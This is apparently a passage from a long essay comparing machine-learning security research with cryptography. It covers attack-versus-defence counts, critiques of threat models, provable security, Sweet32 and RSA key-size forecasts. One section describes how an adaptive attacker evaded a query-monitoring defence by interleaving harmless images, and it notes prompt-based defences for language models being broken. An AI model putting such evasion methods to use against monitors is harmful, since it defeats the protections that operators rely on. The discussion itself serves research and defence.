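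The direction of the result is believable, but its size is uncertain. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 papers cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Leaving out only a paper on attacks against models that the attacker can only query (172 attacks, 5 defences) lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out only a paper on certified defences (19 attacks, 162 defences) raises it to 1.92. The average ratio of 2.15 is also too high as a summary, because averaging ratios gives too much weight to surveys that cite more attacks. For example, a survey at 2 to 1 and another at 1 to 2 average 1.25 instead of 1. Pooled, the 15 surveys cite 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68 to 1.

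AI venues are nearly balanced overall, but they also differ widely from one another. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine learning conferences, each have slightly more defences than attacks in the sample. Computer vision conferences have far more attacks than defences, up to 17 to 1.

A citation count measures what survey writers chose to cite, as Zhang acknowledges. A survey of one type of attack will naturally cite attacks, and the five most lopsided surveys each cover one type of attack. The count can't measure how many defence papers reviewers rejected, or how much work went into attack or defence papers.

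Zhang's count also excludes papers that were neither mainly offensive nor mainly protective, which Zhang classed as "other". A paper on why adversarial examples exist would probably be in that group. The count is therefore decent evidence that attacks outnumber defences, but almost no evidence of how many explanations the field publishes.

### Four proposed causes

Zhang proposes several causes for the shortage of defences, of which four can be checked a little against the available evidence.

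Novelty is the simplest explanation. Every new model is a new target, so an old technique that works on it can make a new paper. If this were a strong effect, surveys of language models should cite more attacks per defence than other surveys do. The four in Zhang's sample cite 156 attacks and 86 defences, a ratio of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the other eleven. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it means little because the four surveys' individual ratios range from 0.8 to 5.1.

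Zhang also argues that reviewers judge attacks leniently and defences harshly. For example, attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates a model sends while learning often work best when the model learns from one record at a time, but a defence has to hold in realistic settings and keep the model useful. The history of broken defences fits this argument only partly. In 2018, ICLR's reviewers accepted seven defences that relied on hidden gradients, and the harsh test came after publication. Reviewers may have become stricter since. Rejection rates for both kinds of paper would settle the matter, but Zhang's data do not include them.

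Cost probably explains the shortage of defences in use better than it explains the shortage of papers about them. It clearly matters for hardware, where a laboratory can extract a neural network from a chip with fairly accessible measuring equipment, while protecting the chip may mean redesigning it. But many defences are easy to propose. Some of the defences for language models that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 were only extra instructions in the prompt.

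The remaining cause is industrial secrecy. Companies have reasons to hide how they protect their models, while outsiders benefit from publishing attacks on them. The literature may therefore make security in practice look worse than it is. Secrecy makes this hard to test, but the few companies that have described their systems report defences that academic papers usually leave out.

These are causes of the shortage of defences, and not all of them apply to explanations. A theorist has no chips to redesign and usually no trade secrets to keep. But a theorist still has to make a claim about untested cases and wait for someone to refute it, while a colleague can publish an attack on the latest model.

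### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Other critics think researchers have been studying the wrong attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% used standard benchmarks in their experiments. Only three gave a cost in dollars, according to Apruzzese and colleagues' slides for a 2023 talk, and none counted the attacker's working time.

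That omission matters for anyone who wants to predict how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords) past a detector, organisers ranked teams by how few queries they used. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. The winners' attack took fewer queries, which is the usual measure, but probably more time.

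Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for real attacks in a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. Victims may not notice or report such attacks, but the attacks would be hard to miss if these three kinds made up 30% of all cyberattacks.

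They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used old tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling. The sample would miss the best adversarial examples, however, because those would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless. The slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" as the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

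*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade a network monitor. But attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could carry out much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best.

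In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the field allows attackers too many assumptions and defenders too few. They criticize a published attack in which a hospital employee opens a patient's record without alerting the system that detects improper access. The employee has full access to the detection model and, even in the version that is harder for the attacker, knows 30% of a week's access log, or nearly 25,000 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about 140 entries. Anyone in the IT department who could get the rest could probably bypass the detector altogether.

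Their own remedy is to watch for the attacker's preparations, since attacks on a hosted model usually send many nearly identical queries. In their tests on a small image classifier, an attack that did not use gradients succeeded in all 100 trials without monitoring, and in 13 when a monitor called Blacklight blocked users who sent similar images. But when the attacker adapted by putting enough harmless images between the suspicious ones, the success rate rose to almost 100%. Eykholt and colleagues reply that this takes time and money and requires a correct guess about the monitor's memory. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concludes that such monitors do not yet provide security. Monitoring also does not stop an attacker who has their own copy of the model.

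Whether a robust model is worth having depends on how common attacks are. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a simple formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else, and that all mistakes cost the same. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p and the robust model's is 1 − A + z, so the robust model is better only if

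z < pA.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well overall. Real robust models do worse than this calculation assumes. The best one on CIFAR-10 loses 5.9 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images and still mislabels about a quarter of attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that threshold falls to about 0.08%. A bank and a photo-album company could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about the same model.

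The usual reply to these critics is that today's attackers are a poor guide to future ones. Athalye and colleagues thought it meaningless to limit an attacker's computation artificially, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out more powerful attackers. The critics' evidence also comes mostly from spam, phishing and malware detectors, which outsiders can barely observe. But anyone can type into a chatbot, and anyone who downloads an open model can compute its gradients, so the critics are probably right about spam filters and much less so about language models.

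### The case for attacks

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, is less worried about the imbalance. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2020) compares the field to cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, in the 1990s. Attacks were easy then too, and new defences were soon broken, but "eventually the science settled down" as people came to understand how attack and defence interact. He expects most real attackers to go through the ordinary software around a model. Someone who can hack the system and swap the labels for "gun" and "turtle" doesn't need to make a turtle that the model mistakes for a gun. He still wants researchers to keep attacking models, because people learn how the models work by attacking them.

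Zhang replies that an early phase should end. In the 16 papers' citations, the gap between attacks and defences opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but surveys take years to catch up with new work, so this may mean nothing. Schneier gave no date by which machine learning security would settle down. This makes the comparison hard to test, since six more years of broken defences don't refute it.

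A better argument for attacks is that some of them test a theory. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories and mathematical theorems do. Herley and van Oorschot give an example from ordinary software. Engineers used to assume that attackers who couldn't insert their own code into a program couldn't make it do anything malicious. Researchers then showed that attackers could do so by stringing together pieces of the program's own code, which changed what engineers believed about a whole class of defences.

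Athalye and colleagues' attacks similarly identified a common fault that readers could look for in the next defence. An attack study can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought. Researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the earlier tests.

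By this standard, even a clever new jailbreak is worth little if everyone already considered the model breakable. Herley and van Oorschot complain that attack papers too often omit the belief being tested, and suggest that authors name the hypothesis their experiment could disprove. They also report that one workshop tried for three years to make authors state their hypotheses, with almost no effect, because enforcing this would have left the organisers with no papers.

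## How cryptography defines and proves security

Cryptographers also spent a long time proposing schemes and breaking one another's. Rogaway (2004) writes in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that before 1982, the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had tried to attack it and failed. Much of the field has since adopted a three-step method. Cryptographers define security as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the scheme. They state a hardness assumption, a precise claim that some computational problem takes too much work to solve. Then they give a reduction, a proof that anyone who wins the game could also solve the problem. The result covers every attacker the game allows, including those using methods not yet invented.

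### Keys and perfect secrecy

An encryption scheme uses a key to turn a message into a scrambled version called the ciphertext. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, which *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives in English. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it, so only the key has to stay secret. Any secret may leak, and an army can change a key much more easily than it can replace all its cipher machines.

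In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon made the same assumption and asked how much an enemy with unlimited time could learn from a ciphertext. A system has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext leaves the enemy's estimate of the message unchanged. For example, two friends could secretly flip a coin and agree to swap "yes" and "no" if it lands heads. An eavesdropper who hears "yes" learns nothing, because either answer was equally likely to produce it. But the friends need a new coin flip for every answer, because if they reuse one, the eavesdropper can tell whether two answers were the same. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy always requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so the key must be about as long as everything the sender will ever encrypt with it.

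Most systems therefore aim only to make the enemy's work impractically long, which is much harder to guarantee. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys. A machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to try them all, but people solve these ciphers by hand by counting letters and guessing the key a piece at a time. Shannon noted that many ciphers resisted every known attack until someone devised a new one.

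Shannon saw two possible remedies. A designer could describe attacks generally enough to cover any method, and then build a cipher to resist them. Or the designer could show that breaking the cipher requires solving a problem already known to be laborious. He could not yet turn either idea into a theorem.

### A guessing game

In the early 1980s, the graduate students Goldwasser and Micali made the second idea precise for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt. Existing systems such as RSA relied on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Their paper *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) pointed out that a function can be hard to reverse and still reveal part of the message. In poker played by telephone, for example, a player who can work out the suit of an encrypted card can cheat without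 learning its number. These systems also encrypted a given message to the same ciphertext every time, so an eavesdropper who expected either "buy" or "sell" could encrypt both words with the published key and see which one matched.

Goldwasser and Micali called their stricter goal semantic security. It requires that seeing the ciphertext not help an attacker efficiently compute anything about the message. If 70% of a firm's messages are "sell", an attacker who always guesses "sell" is right 70% of the time without intercepting anything, and seeing the ciphertext should not let anyone do noticeably better. Semantic security is Shannon's perfect secrecy, limited to attackers with a feasible amount of computation.

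Semantic security is awkward to prove directly, because there is no end to the things an attacker might want to know. Goldwasser and Micali therefore also defined a simpler test, which cryptographers now usually present as a game:

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker picks two messages of the same length.
3. The challenger flips a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
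4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computation can do noticeably better than a blind guess, which wins half the time. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any scheme that meets this definition is also semantically secure. A scheme that always encrypts a message the same way cannot meet it, so encryption has to involve randomness.

Scoring the game takes no judgement, since the guess either matches the coin or doesn't. The rules also specify exactly what the attacker may do. In this version the attacker only listens, but in stricter versions it can also ask the challenger to decrypt other ciphertexts. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, asked whether machine learning could have threat models as precise as these, and described the field's state at the time as "Pre-Shannon", a phrase credited to Carlini.

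### From a hard problem to a proof

Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme encrypts one bit (a 0 or a 1) at a time. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 77 and 6. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number x and sends the remainder when x² is divided by 77. To send a 1, the sender does the same with 6x². If x is 3, the results are 9 for a 0 and 54 for a 1. If x is 10, they are 23 and 61. The receiver knows the private key, the factorization 77 = 7 × 11, and divides the number received by 7. A remainder of 1, 2 or 4 means 0, and a remainder of 3, 5 or 6 means 1.

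77 is easy to factor, but a real key would use a number hundreds of digits long. The hardness assumption is that, without the factors, nobody can tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and Micali could not prove this, so they relied on mathematicians having worked on such problems for centuries without finding a fast method. The assumption fails if someone learns to factor the number, so users have to estimate how much factoring methods will improve.

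The reduction starts by supposing that someone has a program that wins the game. Say it answers "first" 10 percentage points more often for encryptions of one 1,000-bit message than for encryptions of another. Changing one message into the other a single bit at a time takes at most 1,000 steps. The changes in how often the program answers "first" must add up to 10 points, so at least one step must account for 0.01 points or more. Anyone can find such a step by encrypting the messages along the way and running the program many times on the encryptions of each.

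The messages before and after that step differ in only one bit. Someone who wants to classify a number of unknown kind can put it in the position of that bit and encrypt the other 999 bits normally. The program then receives a valid encryption of one message or the other, depending on the number's kind. Its answers therefore classify the number slightly better than guessing would. The assumption rules out even that slight advantage, so if the assumption is true, the program cannot exist.

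*Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) describes a reduction as a wrapper that turns a program for breaking the scheme into a program for solving the hard problem. Researchers can therefore study a few hard problems instead of attacking each scheme separately, and what they learn applies to every scheme built on those problems. Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, had to study thirteen image defences one by one.

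A proof can also predict the result of an attack that its authors never considered. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack on a widely used standard for encrypting with RSA. The attack did not work on OAEP, an alternative that Bellare and Rogaway had designed a few years earlier without this attack in mind, and the company behind the standard switched to OAEP. Their proof had correctly predicted that OAEP would resist the attack, but in 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in it. Others soon repaired the proof for RSA, although the new version gave a weaker guarantee.

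### Putting a number on it

Goldwasser and Micali's theorem shows that an efficient attacker's advantage over guessing becomes negligible as keys get longer, but it does not state how long a key must be, which an engineer needs to know. In the 1990s Bellare and Rogaway began to prove results with explicit numbers, an approach called concrete security.

Bellare and Rogaway measure an attacker's success by its advantage, which is the probability that it answers "real" when facing the real scheme, minus the probability that it answers "real" when facing an idealised one. An attacker with an advantage of 0.9 is doing very well, and one with an advantage of 2^−40 is doing badly. Bellare and Rogaway do not fix a threshold below which a scheme counts as secure, so the user decides how much risk is acceptable.

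The definition works well for block ciphers, which scramble a fixed number of bits (128 for AES) under a secret key. In the game, the attacker submits any blocks they like and gets back either the cipher's outputs or those of a random permutation, which randomly assigns each possible block its own output block. The attacker has to work out which of the two produced the outputs.

One of the first theorems of this kind concerned the CBC-MAC, a method that uses a block cipher to compute a short tag for a message. A bank can attach the tag to a payment order so that the recipient can check that nobody has altered it. Suppose an attacker sees correct tags for q messages of m blocks each and then tries to forge a tag for a new message of the same length. The theorem gives

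chance of forgery ≤ A + 2m²q²/2^n,

where A is the advantage that an attacker with similar resources could get against the block cipher itself. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, works this out for AES and a billion messages of one kilobyte. Each message has 64 blocks, so the second term is about 2^−55, or one in 36 quadrillion. With a cipher that uses 64-bit blocks, the same calculation gives a figure above 1,000. A probability cannot exceed 1, so in that case the theorem guarantees nothing.

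If a forger succeeded more often than the formula allows and the cipher had no weakness, the theorem would be false. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the chance of forgery, and the true chance might be far lower. Bellare points out that attacks provide a lower limit. The best attack on the CBC-MAC succeeds after roughly 2^(n/2) messages, and for short messages the proof stops guaranteeing security at about the same number. Together, the proof and the attack show fairly precisely when the method fails. Machine learning has plenty of attacks that show the minimum weakness of a defence, but usually no proof that rules out stronger attacks.

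### The birthday bound and Sweet32

The second term in the formula comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs. Among q random blocks there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n. The expected number of matches, or collisions, is therefore about

q²/2^(n+1).

With a 64-bit cipher and 2^32 blocks (32 gigabytes of data), the expected number of collisions is 2^64/2^65, or 1/2. The chance of at least one collision is lower, about 39%, because there is sometimes more than one. With a 128-bit cipher and 2^40 blocks (16 terabytes), the expected number is 2^80/2^129 = 2^−49, or about one in 560 trillion.

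Collisions matter because of the way programs encrypt long messages. In a common method called CBC, the program combines each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext, using a bit-by-bit operation called XOR, and then encrypts the result. If two blocks of ciphertext are equal, the inputs to the cipher were equal too. Even if the cipher has no weakness, an eavesdropper can then calculate the XOR of the two message blocks and, if they already know one block, work out the other.

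Cryptographers had known this for years, but 64-bit ciphers stayed in use. *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016) explains why engineers were not worried. The attacker needs to know part of the message, each gigabyte reveals only a few secret bits, and nobody had demonstrated the attack on a major internet protocol. One international standard called it safe to use a single key for up to 2^(n/2) blocks, where the chance of a collision is already 39%.

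Bhargavan and Leurent then carried out the attack, which they named Sweet32. They used code in the victim's browser to send a huge number of requests, each containing the same secret, and recorded the encrypted traffic. After 19 hours and about 785 gigabytes, they could recover a password sent through OpenVPN, a program for private connections that used a 64-bit cipher by default. A similar attack took 38 hours to recover a login cookie from a website connection encrypted with Triple-DES, another 64-bit cipher. By the formula, that much traffic should contain a few hundred collisions. The attacker needs so many because most do not pair a secret block with a known one.

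Makers of browsers and encryption software responded by disabling these ciphers or changing keys more often. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021) reports that NIST decided to disallow Triple-DES after 2023.

The theory correctly predicted how much data would put a 64-bit cipher at risk, long before anyone tried an attack on a real connection. It did not cover whether someone could find a way to make a browser send 785 gigabytes under one key, so engineers had to judge that for themselves, and many got it wrong.

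### Why people trust AES

The CBC-MAC formula also contains A, the attacker's advantage against the cipher, and nobody has proved that A is small for AES. Bellare calls the design of such basic components "more an art than a science". People trust AES because of the way NIST chose it, the arguments for its design, and a long record of failed attacks.

NIST had reason to choose its new encryption standard in public, because people suspected a back door in the previous one, DES. DES came from IBM, but the National Security Agency had adjusted it and shortened its key from 64 to 56 bits. According to Route Fifty's *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (2001), the competition for a successor drew more than 1,400 pages of comment and analysis. NIST accepted 15 candidates in 1998, and each team had a good reason to look for flaws in the other entries. NIST then narrowed the candidates to five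 and in 2000 picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

Daemen and Rijmen designed AES to resist two powerful families of attack. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker tracks how a chosen difference between two messages spreads through the cipher. In linear cryptanalysis, the attacker looks for simple statistical relations between message, ciphertext and key. AES repeats a scrambling step, called a round, 10 to 14 times, and each round passes the data through small substitution tables. Any differential pattern that lasts four rounds must involve at least 25 of these tables, and it gets through each with a probability of at most 2^−6. Multiplying these probabilities gives at most 2^−150 for the whole pattern, which is too small to be useful when there are only 2^128 possible blocks.

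This comes close to Shannon's first remedy, but it covers only two families of attack and makes simplifying assumptions about how the probabilities combine. *AES Security and the Wide Trail Strategy* quotes *The Design of Rijndael* as calling the approach "a design philosophy, not a proof technique".

The record of attacks on AES is reassuring. Mouha lists one that breaks 7 of the 10 rounds of the 128-bit version, but it takes 2^99 steps and 2^97 messages with their ciphertexts. The fastest listed attack on all 10 rounds takes 2^125.87 steps, which is about a quarter of the 2^128 needed to try every key but still far too many to carry out. An attack on the full 256-bit version takes only 2^99.5 steps, but it requires messages encrypted under several keys that are related in a way the attacker knows. After its review, NIST concluded that AES needed no technical changes.

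Cryptographers ultimately trust AES because skilled people have tried to break it and failed, which was also the only kind of evidence available before 1982. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for a typical machine learning defence, because so many people have attacked the same cipher for over twenty years. They can also measure partial progress by counting the rounds they have broken. An AI company may replace its model after a few months, and much of what attackers learned about the old model may not apply to the new one.

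### Were the definitions inevitable?

Rogaway argues that cryptography's definitions reflect the tastes of the people who made them, and were not simply waiting to be found. Early researchers came from theoretical computer science, where people valued elegance and studied what happens as problems grow without limit. As a result, their definitions did not fit block ciphers, which almost everyone who encrypted anything was using. Rogaway adds that researchers in the United States mostly took up proofs, while the study of attacks on ciphers flourished in Europe, Israel and Japan.

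Rogaway gives an example from his own work. In 1997 he, Bellare and two colleagues defined encryption with a shared key. They assumed that encryption must use randomness and that it should protect only privacy, leaving other tools to detect tampering. But programmers often failed to supply good random numbers, and many expected encryption to detect tampering too. Between 2000 and 2006 Rogaway and others developed a different definition. It replaces the random numbers with a value, such as a counter, that the user must never repeat, and it requires the scheme to reject altered messages. The current version of the protocol that secures web connections permits only schemes of this kind.

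Oded Goldreich, another leading cryptographer, takes the opposite view. In a 2006 essay that Rogaway quotes, Goldreich insisted that "cryptographic research is indeed part of science".

Rogaway's evidence shows that a community can choose its questions badly and take years to notice, but not that the answers are a matter of taste. Collisions appear after about 2^32 blocks of a 64-bit cipher whatever anyone prefers, and the 1997 definition lost ground partly because programmers kept making mistakes with it. This is mildly encouraging for machine learning. If good definitions were choices that people revised after seeing how they worked in practice, the field may still be able to progress without an obvious definition of "harmful". But encryption had a clear goal from the beginning, and Rogaway's account does not show that every security problem has one.

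### The dispute over proofs

The strongest critics of this method have been Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography. Since the mid-2000s they have argued in a long series of papers that the term "provable security" misleads the public, though they do not object to proofs as such. Goldreich wrote the 2006 essay to answer them, but Bellare had already conceded several of their points in 1999.

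One complaint concerns loose reductions. Suppose that a problem takes 2^100 operations to solve, and that a reduction turns any attack on a scheme into a solution that takes 2^40 times as long as the attack. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^60 operations, and a well-funded attacker could carry out an attack longer than that. Koblitz and Menezes found that designers sometimes recommend key sizes as if no such gap existed. Bellare suggests measuring the gap, then either using longer keys or finding a better proof. He compares two signature schemes that rest on the same assumption and recommends one because only its reduction is tight. This advice works for designers who check the size of the gap, but it doesn't resolve Koblitz and Menezes's complaint about designers who don't check.

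Koblitz and Menezes also argue that the games leave out real attacks. An attacker may learn a key by timing a computation, measuring a chip's power use or causing it to make errors, and the standard definitions include none of these methods. Bellare agrees that the proofs do not cover such attacks and suggests extending the definitions to include them. Koblitz and Menezes doubt that this will work, because attackers keep finding new methods that the definitions omit. They add that proofs can do harm, because a designer who removes every feature that the proof does not need may remove one that would have stopped an attack outside the model.

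Other criticisms concern the proofs themselves. Some were wrong, as with OAEP, and Koblitz and Menezes blame these errors partly on conference deadlines and hurried reviewing. Some rest on contrived assumptions that few people have studied, and occasionally the assumption merely restates the claim that the scheme is secure. Bellare advises preferring schemes with weaker assumptions, though he admits that cryptographers often cannot tell which of two assumptions is weaker.

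The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Like Koblitz and Menezes, Bellare finds the term "provable security" somewhat misleading, and he sometimes calls it "reductionist security" because a proof only transfers trust from one problem to another. He thinks schemes designed this way have better guarantees than those designed by intuition, while Koblitz and Menezes put more weight on traditional attempts to break them. Sweet32 supports Bellare, because engineers ignored a limit that the proofs had already given. Koblitz and Menezes are supported by attacks that measure a chip's power use, which can reveal the key even when the designer has satisfied every condition of a proof.

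## How cryptographers forecast the cost of an attack

A reduction ties a scheme to a hard problem, but whoever chooses a key still has to know how much work that problem takes and when an attacker will be able to do that much. The longest record of such forecasts is for RSA. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can work out the private key. People have forecast the work needed for factoring since the 1970s. Their early forecasts were very inaccurate, but later ones, over short ranges, were accurate to within about 30%.

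### Forty quadrillion years

*Factoring* (Schneier, 1995) collects early forecasts about factoring that proved wrong. In 1976 the mathematician Richard Guy wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored ordinary numbers of about 80 digits before the end of the century. The record passed 80 digits in the 1980s and reached 100 in 1989. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. The inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read a message protected by a 129-digit number. About 600 volunteers with 1,600 machines did so in April 1994, after about eight months.

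Atkins, Graff and colleagues point out in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* that Rivest assumed a machine able to do one multiplication of 125-digit numbers per nanosecond, a speed that was barely conceivable even in 1994. At that speed, his figure implies about 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications. The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 needed at most a tenth as many, so Atkins and colleagues suspect he miscounted a zero.

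The much larger error was to leave out better algorithms. With a method that mathematicians invented later, the same imaginary machine would have had a fair chance of factoring the 129-digit number in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate. Rivest had estimated how long one method would take, but people assumed that no method could be faster. Designers of image defences made much the same mistake when they tested against a single attack.

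Schneier concluded that "making predictions is foolish", but he still forecast how long a number people would be able to factor. That length had been doubling every decade, so he predicted 8,192 bits for 2025. The record that year was 829 bits. Rivest's 1990 key-length table was too low. Its average estimate for 2020, which assumed an attacker with $25 million, was 677 bits.

### A formula for the work

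The best factoring methods look for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 77, the squares of 9 and 2 both leave 4. So 77 divides 9² − 2² = (9 − 2) × (9 + 2) = 7 × 11, which gives its factors, 7 and 11. For a large N, a program first searches (or "sieves") for numbers whose remainders have only small prime factors. It then solves a huge system of equations to find a combination of these remainders whose product is a square. The volunteers of 1994 used a method called the quadratic sieve. The number field sieve, which John Pollard invented in 1988, has since replaced it. The newer method works with smaller numbers, which are more likely to have only small prime factors.

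The expected work of the number field sieve is roughly proportional to

L(N) = exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The argument for this formula is heuristic. The full version also adds a term to 1.923. This term shrinks to zero as N grows, but nobody knows its size for the numbers used in practice. Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* therefore warns against reading L(N) as a count of operations. For a 155-digit number, L(N) is 2 × 10^19, over 60 times the number of operations the real computation needed.

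Ratios work better because most of the error cancels. If factoring N took time t, a slightly longer number M should take about t × L(M)/L(N). For an 829-bit number, ln N is 829 × 0.6931, or about 574.6, and the exponent in the formula is 54.84. For 896 bits the exponent is 56.74. The difference is 1.90, and e^1.90 is about 6.7, so 896 bits should take about 7 times as much work as 829. For 1,024 bits the exponent is 60.14, which means about 30 times as much work as 896. RSA keys are so long because, at these lengths, it takes about 25 extra bits to double the attacker's work, whereas a good cipher needs only one.

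Forecasts based on such ratios have done well in practice. Atkins and colleagues describe one, based on a 116-digit number, that factoring a 120-digit number would take 950 mips-years. (A mips-year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions per second.) It took about 825. The same method gives about 4,200 mips-years for the 129-digit number, which took between 4,000 and 6,000. Both calculations used the formula for the quadratic sieve. The formula for the number field sieve does equally well. *RSA and Discrete Logs Crumble A Bit More* (2019) reports that factoring a 795-bit number took 900 core-years, or years of work for one processor core. From this the formula predicts about 2,400 core-years for an 829-bit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) gives the actual figure as roughly 2,700 on the same reference processor.

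### Key sizes by year

The formula contains no dates. In 2001 Lenstra and Verheul added them by making explicit assumptions about hardware, money and algorithms.

They started from DES, the predecessor of AES, and assumed that businesses could trust it until 1982. Breaking DES takes about 500,000 mips-years, so they treated that much work as out of reach in 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. On those assumptions, 2.94 × 10^14 mips-years would be out of reach in 2020.

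Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that better algorithms would halve the work of factoring a given number every 18 months, as they roughly had over the previous 25 years. Between 1999 and 2020 this makes a factor of 2^14, or 16,384. Their starting point was a 512-bit number that a team had factored in 1999 for less than 10,000 mips-years. A key for 2020 therefore had to be

2.94 × 10^14 × 16,384 / 10,000 ≈ 4.8 × 10^14

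times as hard to factor as that number, and L(N) turns this into 1,881 bits.

The next table compares their recommendations with the public records. Their own table skips odd years before 2000, so the figure for 1999 is an interpolation.

| Record | Date | Last listed year for which Lenstra and Verheul accepted this length | Length they recommended for the year of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | August 1999 | 1986 | about 915 |
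| 768 bits | December 2009 | 1994 | 1,323 |
| 795 bits | December 2019 | 1994 | 1,825 |
| 829 bits | February 2020 | 1996 | 1,881 |
| 862 bits | September 2026 | 1996 | 2,236 |
| 896 bits | September 2026 | 1998 | 2,236 |

Nobody has publicly factored a key of the length recommended for that year, so the recommendations have held up as safe minimum lengths, which is all Lenstra and Verheul intended. The recommendations would be poor forecasts of when keys would be broken, and the gap has grown from 13 years to 28. However, public records may understate what attackers can do. Lenstra and Verheul tell a story that after Mike Wiener presented a design in 1993 for a million-dollar machine that could find a DES key in 3.5 hours, someone offered him a similar five-year-old machine for 15% less.

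The assumption about algorithms probably explains much of the growing gap. The 512-bit number took about 20 years' work on a 450 MHz PC. If processors had improved only in clock speed, the formula would give about 160,000 core-years for 829 bits on the 2.1 GHz processors of 2020. The actual work was about 60 times less. Lenstra and Verheul had expected better algorithms alone to reduce the work by a factor of more than 10,000. Newer processors also do more per clock tick, so algorithms probably contributed less than a factor of 60, though the comparison is rough.

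Forecasters still disagree about such assumptions. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists minimum lengths for 2026 of 2,236 bits from the 2001 method, 1,569 from Lenstra's 2004 update of it, and 2,048 from NIST. By the sieve formula, factoring a 2,236-bit number takes about 130,000 times as much work as factoring a 1,569-bit one. Over 25 years, uncertainty about hardware and algorithms matters far more than any error in the formula over a short step.

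### The records of September 2026

The public record stayed at 829 bits for six and a half years and then fell twice in 16 days, as Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, recounts. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3 with the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with Claude. In both cases the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the chips that AI companies use to train models, and ran it on idle machines. Lu estimated the cost at 13.5 GPU-years, worth about $400,000 at market prices. Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

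These records are only a weak test of the formula. It predicts that 896 bits should take 2.6 times as much work as 862, and the reported amounts of work differ by a factor of 2.2. That is decent agreement, since the two men may have used different GPUs. The step from 829 to 862 bits can't be used as a test, because there is no reliable way to convert core-years into GPU-years.

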